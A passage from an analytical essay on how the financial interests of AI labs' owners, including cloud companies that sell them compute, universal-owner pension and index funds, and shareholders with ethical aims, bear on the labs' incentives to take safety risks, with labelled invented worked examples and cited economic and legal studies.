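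In late 2026, prices and use moved as the theory predicts. Paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that models process), rose 79% between October and November while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Customers' total spending rose only 8%, so the labs processed far more tokens for slightly more revenue. The price of renting AI chips also rose. One month of data is weak evidence, and the average price may have fallen partly because customers moved to smaller models, which need less compute per token. Still, companies that rent out chips probably did better in November than companies that sell tokens.

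The essay fits the cloud companies less well as shareholders. If competition pushed the price of models down to cost, the labs would make hardly any profit, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose much of its value. Amazon therefore wants AI to be cheap so that it can sell more compute, but it also wants Anthropic to profit from its models. Spolsky explains why a cloud company would want to sell more compute, but not why it would buy part of a lab.

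### Investors with something to sell

Established companies often invest in start-ups for reasons besides the return. Economists call such companies strategic investors, as opposed to financial investors, who want only a return. In a 1993 survey cited in *Strategic Investing and Financial Contracting in Start-ups*, 93% of corporate venture capitalists, who make these investments for their companies, put benefits to the company's main business first.

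Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, found that a start-up should take a strategic investor's money if its product complements the investor's, because the investor then has an extra reason to help. If the product is a mild substitute, taking some of the investor's sales, the start-up does better with an independent venture capitalist. Anthropic is both a complement and a substitute for Google, since it is a large buyer of Google's chips and competes with Gemini. Fulghieri and Sevilir (2009) describe the choice as one between possible synergies and a possible conflict of interest, and note that there was little theory about such corporate investors.

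A later paper, *Strategic versus Financial Investors* (Arping and Falconieri, 2009), comes closer to the critics' worry. It argues that a company that funds a start-up partly to increase demand for its own products is bad at closing weak projects. For example, an investor might have to choose between closing a project now to recover $50 million and continuing with a 40% chance of receiving $100 million. A financial investor would close it, because the expected return from continuing is only $40 million. A supplier that would also earn $40 million from new orders if the project succeeded would continue, because its expected return is 40% of $140 million, or $56 million. The founder can foresee that the supplier will keep the project going, and so has less reason to work hard.

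The harm from the supplier's reluctance to close a project depends on the size of its extra benefit. If the benefit is small, the supplier can still credibly threaten to close the project, and it is a better backer than a financial investor because it will accept a lower return. If the benefit is moderate, the threat is no longer credible, and the start-up would do better with a financial investor. If the benefit is very large, the supplier is again the better backer, because it will pay enough to make up for its reluctance.

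Arping and Falconieri's theory covers commercial failure, not harm to the public. But investors face a similar choice when a lab considers shelving a dangerous AI model. They can accept a smaller, safer sum now or let the project continue, and an investor whose compute orders depend on the project has more to lose by stopping. Extending the theory from failing projects to dangerous ones seems logically reasonable to me, though no one has tested it with data on AI labs.

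*Financial contracting with strategic investors* (2007) found that, in ordinary start-ups, an investor's strategic aims affected its control rights and the price it paid for shares. Start-ups got higher valuations from corporate investors that competed with them, which the paper attributes to moral hazard, the temptation to serve one's own interest at a partner's expense. This supports the claim that strategic investors have different goals from other shareholders, but it doesn't show whether they tolerate more danger to outsiders.

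FTC staff applied similar reasoning to AI labs in 2025. They thought the partnerships stood out because the investors also supply an essential input, and wrote that shares and revenue sharing might change how a cloud company behaves. They were concerned about competition, because a cloud company might keep compute from its partner's rivals. The passage comes from the fifth section of their report, the section Ferguson advised readers to skip. Critics who argue from this that the public is in danger also have to claim that more compute brings more risk.

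### The contest for cloud customers

The less disputed fourth section of the FTC staff report describes what the cloud companies hoped to gain. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another wanted to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips. A third wrote that its association with a lab had attracted other customers who wanted to train their own models. At least one company had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

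These documents suggest that cloud companies invest in labs to gain market share as well as to profit from the labs' own purchases. A bank that chooses Amazon's cloud because it offers Claude will probably store data there too, and Amazon earns money on both. The lab's success is therefore worth more to Amazon than its profit from selling compute to the lab.

Some of this competition only moves sales from one cloud company to another. If Anthropic shifts a gigawatt of work from Google to Amazon, Amazon gains market share and the total amount of compute stays the same. Competition adds to the total when a cloud company finances a lab that could not otherwise afford the compute, or builds data centres before it has customers for them. One company judged internally that this was fairly safe, because if its lab failed, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

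### A worked illustration

A small example makes it possible to see how the selling and the owning interact. The numbers are invented and describe no real lab.

A lab that uses *q* units of compute makes a profit of 20*q* − *q*². The tenth unit adds 1 to its profit and the eleventh reduces it by 1, so the lab by itself chooses 10 units and earns 100. A cloud investor owns 15% of the lab and keeps a margin of 2 on each unit it sells. The expected loss to the whole market from accidents and misuse is *q*²/2, or 50 when the lab uses 10 units. The cloud investor bears 3% of this loss, because even a huge company is a small part of the economy.

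At 10 units the lab's profit has stopped rising, but the cloud investor would still earn 2 on another unit and lose only about 0.3 through its share of the harm. It wants the lab to keep buying until what it gains from a further unit equals what it loses:

*0.15 × (20 − 2q) + 2 = 0.03q*

The left side is the cloud company's margin plus its share of the change in the lab's profit, and the right side is its share of the additional harm. The solution is about 15.2 units.

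| Who chooses | Share of the lab | Margin per unit | Preferred compute | Lab's profit | Expected harm to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | – | – | 10.0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cloud investor | 15% | 2 | 15.2 | 73 | 115 |
| Full owner that also sells compute | 100% | 2 | 10.8 | 99 | 59 |
| Supplier with no shares | 0% | 2 | 66.7 | −3,111 | 2,222 |
| Cloud investor when compute is scarce | 15% | 0 | 9.1 | 99 | 41 |

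*Invented numbers. Every owner in the table except the lab alone bears 3% of the harm.*

Moving from 10 units of compute to 15.2 makes the cloud investor better off by only about 4, while the lab's other shareholders lose about 23 and the expected harm rises by 65. This result doesn't depend much on the investor's 3% share of the harm. The investor would want more compute than the lab does unless it bore at least a fifth of the harm, and it would want less than the lab if it bore all of it.

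The full owner sells compute at the same margin as the 15% owner but wants only 10.8 units, because it bears all of any fall in the lab's profit. The 15% owner bears 15% of the fall and keeps all of the margin. A small stake therefore distorts an owner's preference more than a large one. If harm is left out, the preferred amount is 10 units plus the margin divided by twice the stake, which gives 16.7 units for a 15% owner and 11 for a full owner. With harm included, the same calculation would give a preferred amount of 13 units for Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI.

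Arping and Falconieri seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since in their theory a supplier with less money in a project is more willing to close it. But their investor lets a weak project continue in the hope of recovering its stake, while the investor in this example damages its stake by pushing a healthy lab too far.

A supplier with no shares would want the lab to buy 66.7 units, at which point the lab would be losing 3,111. The lab's profit falls to zero at 20 units, so the supplier could hope to sell 20 at most unless someone covered the lab's losses. Selling compute still gives the supplier a reason to want more growth, and owning shares weakens it. On this reasoning, a regulator who made Amazon sell its Anthropic shares but let it keep the cloud contract would leave Amazon wanting more growth than before. The shares do harm in this example only if the money paid for them lets the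 lab buy compute it could not otherwise afford.

### When other customers want the same chips

The margin of 2 is a gain only if the cloud company would not otherwise have made the sale. If a bank would have rented the same chips at the same price, the extra margin from renting them to the lab is zero. The cloud investor then prefers 9.1 units, slightly fewer than the lab prefers, because it still bears a little of the harm. It prefers fewer units than the lab whenever the extra margin is below 0.3.

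It could even be negative. FTC staff quoted a document in which one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips. The staff did not name the customers. If a lab paid 1 less per unit than others would, the cloud investor in the example would want the lab to use only about 6 units.

The critics' argument depends on whether compute was scarce, and for much of 2026 it was. In June Microsoft turned to Amazon, its main competitor, for extra capacity to run GitHub, its code-hosting service, Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*. In July executives told *Business Insider* that Microsoft was serving its own Copilot assistant before Azure customers, according to Stanciuc's *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (2026). In September the newsletter The Business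 Index said in *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) that Microsoft had turned customers away and lost ground to Amazon.

The shortage also affected buyers such as Anthropic, which had not expected so much demand for its coding and office products and scrambled for capacity from SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A cloud company that could rent every chip to someone else had little to gain that summer from persuading the lab it had invested in to use more compute.

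This answers the critics well for any one month but less well over several years, because cloud companies respond to a shortage by building more capacity. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in the quarter to September, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026), and The Business Index puts its planned capacity at more than 38 gigawatts by 2032, triple the present amount. When a lab's promise to buy leads a cloud company to build a data centre it would not otherwise have built, all the profit on the lab's purchases is additional. Microsoft also raised its cloud sales quotas by 30% during the shortage, Stanciuc notes, which suggests that it still wanted more orders.

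Scarcity can also raise prices. A cloud company with 100 units of capacity gains 100 if growing demand for AI lifts the rent by 1 per unit, even if it sells no more units. Long contracts at fixed prices delay this gain but don't remove it. The earlier example leaves out this gain by holding the margin constant.

The shortage may also be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in late 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the rising rents that EconoTimes reported for November, unless the two covered different chips or parts of the market. If the overhang lasts, the critics' argument gets stronger. Suppose the compute in the example sells for 5 per unit and costs 3 to supply, of which 2 is for chips and buildings. If the cloud company has already paid for chips and buildings that are sitting idle, selling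 another unit costs it only 1 and adds 4 to its profit. The cloud investor would then want about 21 units, enough to push the lab into a loss.

Take-or-pay contracts soften this effect, because Amazon gains from additional use only when Anthropic outgrows its minimum payment or signs a larger contract.

### Several labs, several suppliers and the care they take

The example assumes one lab with one supplier, but real labs buy from many. The minimum payments Anthropic has promised Amazon are about 12% of its total purchase and lease obligations, and those promised to Google are about 13%. If a cloud investor supplied only 12% of each additional unit, its average margin would fall from 2 to 0.24, and it would prefer 9.8 units, slightly fewer than the lab. Anthropic may buy more than the minimums, and a cloud company can compete for a larger share of any new order. Still, labs' use of many suppliers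 is a serious objection to the critics' argument, and it will become stronger if Anthropic's plans work out. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the Anthropic Direct programme, under which Anthropic leases data centres from other partners to depend less on its competitors. The leases total $125.2 billion over five years.

In the example, nobody else uses the compute that the lab gives up, but a competing lab might take some of its customers and buy that compute, perhaps from the same cloud company. If the competitor bought half of it from that company, the cloud investor would lose only half the margin, but the first lab's restraint would also prevent only half the harm. The investor's preferred amount would then be 12.7 units. Rivalry may have a larger effect on the labs' own choices, since a lab that fears falling behind may use more than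 10 units without encouragement from its investors.

Amazon and Microsoft own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which could make them less keen on a race, since one that wastes the labs' money is bad for an investor in both. Leccese describes a similar effect among venture capitalists, who take competition into account when they hold stakes in rival start-ups and change how involved they get in each. But a race also fills data centres, so a cloud company's interest in selling compute conflicts with its interest as a shareholder.

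The example also assumes that risk depends only on the amount of compute, although a careful lab with a lot of compute may be safer than a careless one with less. Suppose the lab, at 10 units, could halve the expected harm from 50 to 25 by spending 10 on safety tests. The lab alone would gain nothing from this. The cloud investor would pay 1.5 through its shares and save only 0.75 through its portion of the harm, so it would also oppose the tests.

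But safety tests often need compute. If the lab spent half the testing money on the cloud investor's machines at a 40% margin, the investor would earn 2 from the tests and come out 1.25 ahead. It would then favour more caution than the lab's other shareholders because it profits from selling compute, which is also why it favours more growth. That profit would give it no reason to favour delaying a release, since a delay would reduce the use of its chips.

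## The case that owners of the whole market would want more caution

A pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company would have more reason to want AI safety than a cloud company that invests in a lab, even if the cloud company would lose more in an accident. If an AI accident cost the world's listed companies $100 billion, the fund would lose $1 billion, and a cloud investor that bore 3% of the loss would lose $3 billion. But the fund gets little of the profit from taking the risk, because it owns only 1% of the lab and 1% of the cloud company, whereas the cloud investor may own 15% of the lab and keeps the whole margin on the compute it sells. Universal-owner theory starts from this ratio of loss to gain. It was developed for pollution and bank failures, and only a few writers have applied it to AI.

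### An idea from pension funds

Monks and Minow wrote in *Watching the Watchers* (1996) that pension funds could care about pollution and job training. An owner of a single company would reject these as costs that put the company behind its competitors. Hawley and Williams went further in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) and sketched an agenda in which universal owners would help shape public policy, according to Gordon (2022) in *Systematic Stewardship*. Some large funds have adopted the idea. In 2017 the head of Japan's government pension fund said that its return depended mainly on the whole market rather than on particular companies, as Tallarita (2023) notes in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*.

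Condon applied the theory to oil companies in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). Her example, as Gordon describes it, is ExxonMobil, whose products cause about 1% of the world's carbon emissions. Using an economic model that links emissions to output, she calculated that a diversified investor could gain from a very large cut in Exxon's production even if Exxon's shares fell sharply, because the investor's other companies would suffer less from climate change. Kahan and Rock objected that other producers, some of them state-owned, might pump the oil instead.

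Gordon's argument is more about risk than average returns. A fund that owns both Burger King and McDonald's is hardly affected when one takes customers from the other, but it can't escape systemic risk, which Gordon calls "systematic". His main examples are climate change, financial crises and, more tentatively, social unrest. He concludes that index funds, which buy every share in a market index and charge very low fees, should put less effort into improving individual companies and use their votes to reduce these dangers. If activists wanted a large bank to take more risk for more profit, an index fund might do well to side with managers who refused, since the bank's collapse could reduce the value of everything else the fund owned.

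By the same reasoning, a diversified investor is less careful about risks that only the company bears. Suppose a lab could bet everything on one training run, with an even chance of tripling its value or going bankrupt. A founder whose whole fortune was in the lab might well refuse, but a fund with a thousandth of its money there would accept. On average the bet is worth one and a half times the lab's present value, and a loss would barely affect the fund. Universal owners would therefore want more caution only about harm that spreads beyond the lab.

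The case for restraining a single AI lab also depends on whether the lab is more like a bank or an oil company. The failure of one big bank can damage the whole economy, so restraining that bank is worthwhile even if no other bank changes. No single oil company's emissions do that much damage. A lab that lost control of a very capable model would resemble the bank. A lab whose customers used its model for millions of small frauds would be closer to the oil company, because the criminals could switch to another lab's model.

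### The same lab with a different owner

In the earlier example, the lab's profit peaks at 10 units of compute, the cloud company keeps 2 on each unit, and the expected harm to the whole market is half the square of the number of units. An investor with an equal slice of the lab, the cloud company and everything else has the same percentage of each, so the percentages cancel out. It wants the lab to use more compute until the gain from another unit equals all of the additional harm:

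*20 − 2q + 2 = q*

The solution is about 7.3 units, fewer than either the lab or the cloud investor would choose.

| Owner | Share of the harm it bears | Preferred compute | Lab's profit | Expected harm to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | – | 10.0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cloud investor with 15% of the lab | 3% | 15.2 | 73 | 115 |
| Owner of an equal slice of everything | 100% | 7.3 | 93 | 27 |
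| The same owner, if only half the harm reaches its portfolio | 50% | 8.8 | 99 | 39 |
| The same owner, if a fifth of the harm reaches its portfolio | 20% | 10.0 | 100 | 50 |

*Invented numbers, as in the earlier example. For an equal-slice owner, the share of harm is a share of what its slice would bear if all the harm fell on listed companies.*

The whole-market owner also profits from selling compute, because it owns part of the cloud company. Without the margin on those sales, it would want 6.7 units instead of 7.3. The cloud investor prefers 15.2 units, and two other differences explain the gap. First, the whole-market owner holds the lab and the cloud company in equal proportion. This alone would reduce the preferred amount to 10.8 units, the figure for a full owner that also sells compute. Second, it bears all the harm instead of 3%, which reduces the amount from 10.8 units to 7.3.

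The 3% is a reasonable guess for a very large company. Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026) puts the seven biggest American technology companies, which include Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, at roughly 35% of the S&P 500, an index worth more than $50 trillion. That is an average of about $2.5 trillion each. All the world's listed shares are worth very roughly $150 trillion, so a company of average size among the seven has about 1.7% of the total, and one twice as large has 3.3%. At 1.7%, the cloud investor in the example would want 15.8 units, hardly more than before. But market value may be a poor guide to how much harm a company would suffer, since an AI disaster might bring lawsuits and new laws that hit cloud companies especially hard. A cloud investor that bore 10% of the harm would want 12.5 units.

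Kahan and Rock's objection to the Exxon example weakens the case for restraining a single lab. If a competitor took up half the compute the lab gave up, an owner of the whole market would want to hold the lab to 8.4 units. If competitors took up all of it, the owner would have no reason to hold the lab below 10. These figures ignore any profit the competitors made. An owner of the whole market would therefore much rather have a rule that covers every lab than a promise from one.

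The example also leaves out the benefit to the companies that use AI, which a universal owner owns too. Suppose an accounting firm gains 5 from each unit of compute after paying for it. The universal owner would then want 9 units. If the gain were 8, it would want 10, the same as the lab, and above 8 it would want more than the lab. It would still want less than the cloud investor until the gain reached about 32 per unit. The claim that universal owners would be more cautious than cloud investors is therefore fairly robust. Whether they would also be more cautious than the labs depends on AI doing other businesses more harm than good at the margin, and many investors believe it does more good.

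### Shareholders who care about more than money

Universal-owner theory assumes that investors want only to be richer. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that people who own shares, directly or through a fund, also buy electric cars and free-range chicken. If someone would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution, they would presumably want a company they own to do the same. In Hart and Zingales's model, the damage falls entirely on people other than the shareholders, so the shareholders' reason for caution is ethical.

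The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave charity to their owners. Hart and Zingales agree with him when the owners can repair the damage as cheaply as the company could avoid it. They disagree when profit and damage are inseparable. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, a kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who object probably can't undo the damage by donating their dividends to gun control. Similarly, a lab's shareholders couldn't easily recall a model that criminals had already copied.

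In the model, a shareholder votes for the safer action if the weight they give to harm to others is greater than the profit lost divided by the harm avoided. Suppose a lab would earn $300 million by releasing a model now and $200 million by delaying it, and the delay would prevent $250 million of expected harm to outsiders. The $100 million of lost profit is 40% of the harm avoided, so anyone who values a dollar of harm to strangers at more than 40 cents of their own money would vote to delay. If the delay prevented only $100 million of harm, everyone would vote for release, and those who cared about the harm could give away their share of the additional profit.

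In this model, people who would vote against a harmful decision will still pay full price for shares in a company that has already made it, so their ethics affect the company only through their votes. This seriously limits their influence at Anthropic, where the public's shares carry votes but the founders and a trust have control.

### Evidence from airlines and oil companies

Economists first tested the effects of common ownership because they feared it would discourage competition. In a 2014 draft, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied American airlines, many of which had the same large investors. *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021) describes their result as potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership reduced competition.

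Azar, Schmalz and Tecu extended a standard index of market concentration by counting links between airlines that share owners. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, the version published in 2018, reports that those links raised the index by ten times the increase that American antitrust authorities presumed likely to give companies power over prices. The researchers estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. They followed fares on the same routes over time, so permanent differences between routes could not explain the result. They also studied the effects of BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. The 2015 version, *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, explains that the purchase changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares, and that it affected some routes more than others.

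Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disputed this in the same journal. Based on placebo tests, they attributed the measure's correlation with fares to the airlines' market shares, which the measure combines with their ownership. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that the tests did not support that conclusion. Economists have not settled the argument, so the 3% to 7% estimate is not established.

Azar and Vives, in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used airline data to test an idea closer to universal-owner theory. An investor who owns several airlines gains from high fares, but one who also owns hotels, conference organisers and companies whose staff travel may prefer low fares. Azar and Vives found that fares rose with common ownership within the industry and fell with common ownership across industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest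 index managers, was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other investors was associated with higher ones.

This suggests that companies may act as if the rest of their owners' portfolios mattered. In AI, investors with shares in several labs might prefer a less frantic race, but those who also own the labs' customers would want AI to be cheap and plentiful. If labs slowed down to please common owners, the result would look like a cartel from outside, with higher prices and less output, even if the owners' motive was safety. Investors can also gain at the public's expense. Tallarita cites an estimate by Ederer and Pellegrino that the growth of large common owners between 1994 and 2018 moved a great deal of wealth from consumers to companies.

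The best evidence on harm to outsiders concerns carbon emissions. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021), which Gordon cites, Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal used contact records to show that the three index managers focused on large, high-emission companies in which they had a significant stake. Among companies in the MSCI indices, higher ownership by the three was associated with lower emissions in later years, and this association grew stronger as the managers made public climate commitments.

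That is what universal-owner theory predicts, but the study can't fully rule out other explanations. For example, companies that already planned to cut emissions may have attracted more index money. A company can also reduce its own emissions by selling its dirtiest assets. Gordon mentions that BP sold its Alaskan oil business to a private buyer, which ran it in ways that produced more emissions than BP had.

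The managers' support for such causes has also proved fragile. BlackRock voted for 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in the 2021 season and about 4% in 2024. It said the proposals had become worse, but it was also under heavy political attack. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they used their stakes in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. An index manager that asked every AI lab to slow down could expect a similar lawsuit.

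### Directors, fund managers and the right to vote

In the example, cutting the lab's compute from 10 units to 7.3 would reduce the lab's profit by 7 and the cloud company's by 5, but would save the whole market 23. An investor who owns the whole market would still have to persuade the lab's directors to accept the loss of 7.

American courts will not make directors consider the harm their company does to shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors, arguing that because most of Meta's owners were diversified, the directors should consider the damage Meta did to the rest of those shareholders' portfolios. Laster (2024), a vice chancellor of Delaware's business court, rejected the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. The Dayton Daily News quoted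 him as writing that McRitchie had shown at most that "some academics" assumed a different model and that some investor groups would prefer it. Laster added that Delaware could not police such harms through corporate law, because companies that disliked the rules would move to another state.

Directors may still choose to do what the court refused to require. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about the case, Gordon argues that boards already take account of diversified owners, for example when they avoid buying unrelated businesses because investors can diversify more cheaply themselves. He reasons that if a board can consider the wishes of a founder who controls the company, it can also consider those of an index fund. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have even more discretion because both companies are public benefit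 corporations. Shareholders without control have no duty to vote for whatever would maximise one company's profit. A pension fund can therefore consider its whole portfolio when it votes, just as Amazon can consider its cloud business when it votes its shares in other companies.

Fund managers have little reason to use this freedom. Suppose an index manager looks after $1 trillion for a yearly fee of 0.05%. If a campaign for safer AI raised the value of the portfolio by 0.1%, the manager's clients would gain $1 billion and the manager would earn another $500,000 a year, less than a team of specialists would cost. Competing funds would gain just as much without paying for the campaign. Gordon accepts that managers have weak incentives and advises them mostly to respond to proposals from activists, which he describes as "leading from behind".

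Someone else then has to lead. The usual example is Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that won seats on Exxon's board in 2021 with the support of large index managers. Coffee, in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism*, doubts that hedge funds are suited to leading such campaigns, since they can't properly charge the other investors who benefit. He thinks there may be strong demand for campaigns against systemic risk but nobody willing to run them. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts even the demand, because practical obstacles may keep such campaigns from leaving diversified investors better off.

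The managers also serve clients with conflicting interests. Tallarita estimated that many of the index funds with the largest holdings in Exxon would lose from a measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole. A manager that runs both a technology fund and a global fund would face the same problem with AI, since a vote for caution could help one fund's clients and hurt the other's. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita concludes that these conflicts of duty would make the approach ineffective for ambitious goals.

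His objection about control is stronger for AI than for oil. Among the world's 10,000 largest listed companies, 29% have a shareholder who owns more than half the stock, and the other shareholders can do little without that owner's consent. American oil, gas and coal companies are an exception, with 88% of their market value in companies where no insider owns more than 5%. Investors in the main AI labs rarely have as much power as shareholders in those companies. They don't control OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google's AI lab belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes.

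### Universal owners already hold the cloud companies

Index funds and pension funds own a large part of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street alone manage about a fifth of the shares in a typical S&P 500 company. But Amazon's directors, rather than these funds, decide what Amazon does with its stake in Anthropic, and their duty is to Amazon, not to universal owners. Amazon's executives receive much of their pay in its shares, which gain value when Anthropic uses another Amazon data centre and reflect only Amazon's part of any wider harm. To change this, the funds would have to campaign against a profitable line of business at some of their largest holdings, for the small reward in fees described above. At Alphabet they would also need the founders' agreement.

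A fund that tracks the American market may not even want to campaign, because it isn't neutral like the owner in the example. The growth of the seven big technology companies has raised their share of the fund from around 12% a decade ago to about 35%, which makes its interests more like a cloud investor's. If slower AI development cut the value of those seven by a fifth, the fund would lose 7%. To break even, the slowdown would have to prevent an expected loss of nearly 11% in the value of its other companies. When the seven made up 12% of the fund, preventing a loss of less than 3% would have been enough.

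The few writers who apply the theory to AI come mainly from the investment world. *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda on AI*, a 2026 opinion article in the Irish Examiner, argues that a disaster anywhere would hurt institutions that own most of the world economy. It proposes a compact under which large asset owners would give money only to companies and fund managers that met set standards for AI oversight. It cites as a precedent the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code of conduct that large investors took up for American companies in apartheid South Africa.

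A compact would at least deal with the free-rider problem, because the members would share the cost. Its threat to withhold money is less convincing, because an index fund has to buy a company's shares once the index includes them, and Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers when it listed. The compact would probably have more effect if its members voted together or pressed governments for rules, as Hawley and Williams suggested universal owners should.

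A 2026 opinion article in Institutional Investor found that asset owners had working groups and programmes for bias and privacy but almost nothing for the safety of the most capable models. It added that pension funds that invest in private labs through venture funds learn only what the fund's manager chooses to tell them, and that hardly anyone asks those managers whether they looked into safety before investing.

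### Losses that no portfolio records

Even a universal owner that acted perfectly on its financial interest would miss much of the harm. For example, no index would reflect the closure of a family bakery after an AI-assisted fraud. Gordon supports a modest form of the theory but warns that grander versions overlook four things: the people whose money is in the funds have interests besides their savings, many people own few shares or none, much of the economy is privately held, and governments will not give up their power to fund managers.

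The omissions are largest in poor countries. Tallarita examined the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, which managed $1.4 trillion. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but provided only 8% of those companies' revenue. If AI-written malware shut down hospitals in Nigeria, the funds' returns would hardly change.

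Tallarita's point about time, however, is weaker for AI than for climate change. He imagines a measure that would bring the market $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. A fund that owned 1% of the world economy would pay more than $809 million for it in 2023 if it discounted the future by 2% a year, but at most $2 million at 7%, a rate closer to what stock markets use. If the benefits came after only ten years, the same fund would pay about $8.2 billion at 2% and $5.1 billion at 7%. So an investor who thinks the worst dangers of AI are a decade away can take them seriously without being unusually patient.

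The argument is weakest for deaths, because little of the harm shows up in a portfolio's value. Suppose someone spends $50,000 a year and a tenth of that becomes profit for listed companies. If the person dies, the companies lose $5,000 a year, which is worth about $71,000 today at a discount rate of 7%. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when weighing the cost of safety measures. On these assumptions, the portfolio's loss is about half of one percent of the total harm. If the harm outside the portfolio in the earlier example were only as large as the harm to the market, counting both would reduce the best amount of compute from 7.3 units to 5.5.

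A portfolio can't lose more than its whole value, even in a catastrophe that kills everyone. The world's listed shares are worth less than $19,000 for each of its eight billion people, so a fund that weighed only money would treat human extinction as a loss of that size per person. The fund's members would see it differently, but their view can affect a lab only if the fund asks them how to vote its shares and those shares carry enough votes to matter.

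## The case that cloud investors make labs safer, and their record

Defenders of the cloud companies argue that a hyperscaler has more to lose from an unsafe model than a purely financial investor, and more means of making the model safe. When Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into its search engine, the product carries Microsoft's name, and angry customers complain to Microsoft. A pension fund with shares in the same lab has no product or customers to lose.

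### Customers and reputation

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that "people do not use technology they do not trust", which gives the company a commercial reason for care. A bank that keeps its records on Azure and its email on Outlook could move both to a competitor if it stopped trusting Microsoft, so Microsoft could lose sales unrelated to AI because of a scandal over one AI product.

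A rough calculation shows how much caution this could produce. Customers other than OpenAI brought Microsoft about $307 billion in its 2026 fiscal year. If a scandal over an OpenAI model led them to buy 1% less, Microsoft would lose about $3.1 billion of revenue a year. Suppose a delay for more safety tests would cost Microsoft a tenth of a year's revenue from OpenAI, or $2.4 billion, and that the margin is the same on both kinds of sales. If the scandal reduced sales for one year, Microsoft would favour the delay only if it cut the chance of the scandal by nearly 80 percentage points. If sales stayed lower for five years, a cut of 16 points would be enough.

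In the earlier example, the cloud investor wanted more compute than the lab did unless the investor bore at least a fifth of the harm. Its size alone made it bear about 3%. For the defenders to be right about that investor, lawsuits and damage to its reputation would have to raise its share to at least a fifth.

Customers also punish a supplier only for harm they can trace to it. A chatbot that insults people makes the news, but if a criminal uses a model to write a thousand convincing scam emails, the victims will probably never learn which model it was.

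### Assets that a court can reach

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion could cause $50 billion of harm. A court could take at most $5 billion from it, so its owners would have no financial reason to care about the other $45 billion. A company worth $2.5 trillion could pay the whole sum, so it would have to take all of the harm into account.

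This is a good argument for having a large company sell the model, but not for having one own shares in the lab. Shareholders have limited liability, so they normally lose no more than the value of their shares when a court rules against the company. Someone who won a case against Anthropic could not collect from Amazon without showing that Amazon had also done something wrong. That is easier to show when the cloud company builds a model into its own product, as Microsoft does with Bing and Copilot, than when a customer gets Claude through Amazon's marketplace, because that customer's contract is with Anthropic.

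The labs also have far more to lose than they once did. Anthropic's value has risen so much that a court could collect a very large sum from the lab itself.

### Money that can wait

A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years, but Microsoft can keep its OpenAI shares for as long as it likes. It first invested in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. A lab without such a patient backer might have to release whatever it could sell.

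Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for artificial general intelligence from 2021 to 2024, conceded part of this argument in May 2026. Testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders, she accepted that the lab probably needed significant funding to reach its goal, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

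But she also testified that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined and became "more like a product-focused organization" over time. Microsoft was its main backer throughout those years. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", as Roose (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Musk makes a harsher claim in his lawsuit, that OpenAI gave up its mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Microsoft's money did not stop OpenAI from turning to products, although a lab with less patient investors might have done so sooner.

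Amazon can wait years for its shares in Anthropic to pay off, but Anthropic needs sales to pay Amazon's cloud bills on time. Everything that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic would cover only about twenty months of the minimum payments it owes them under its cloud contracts.

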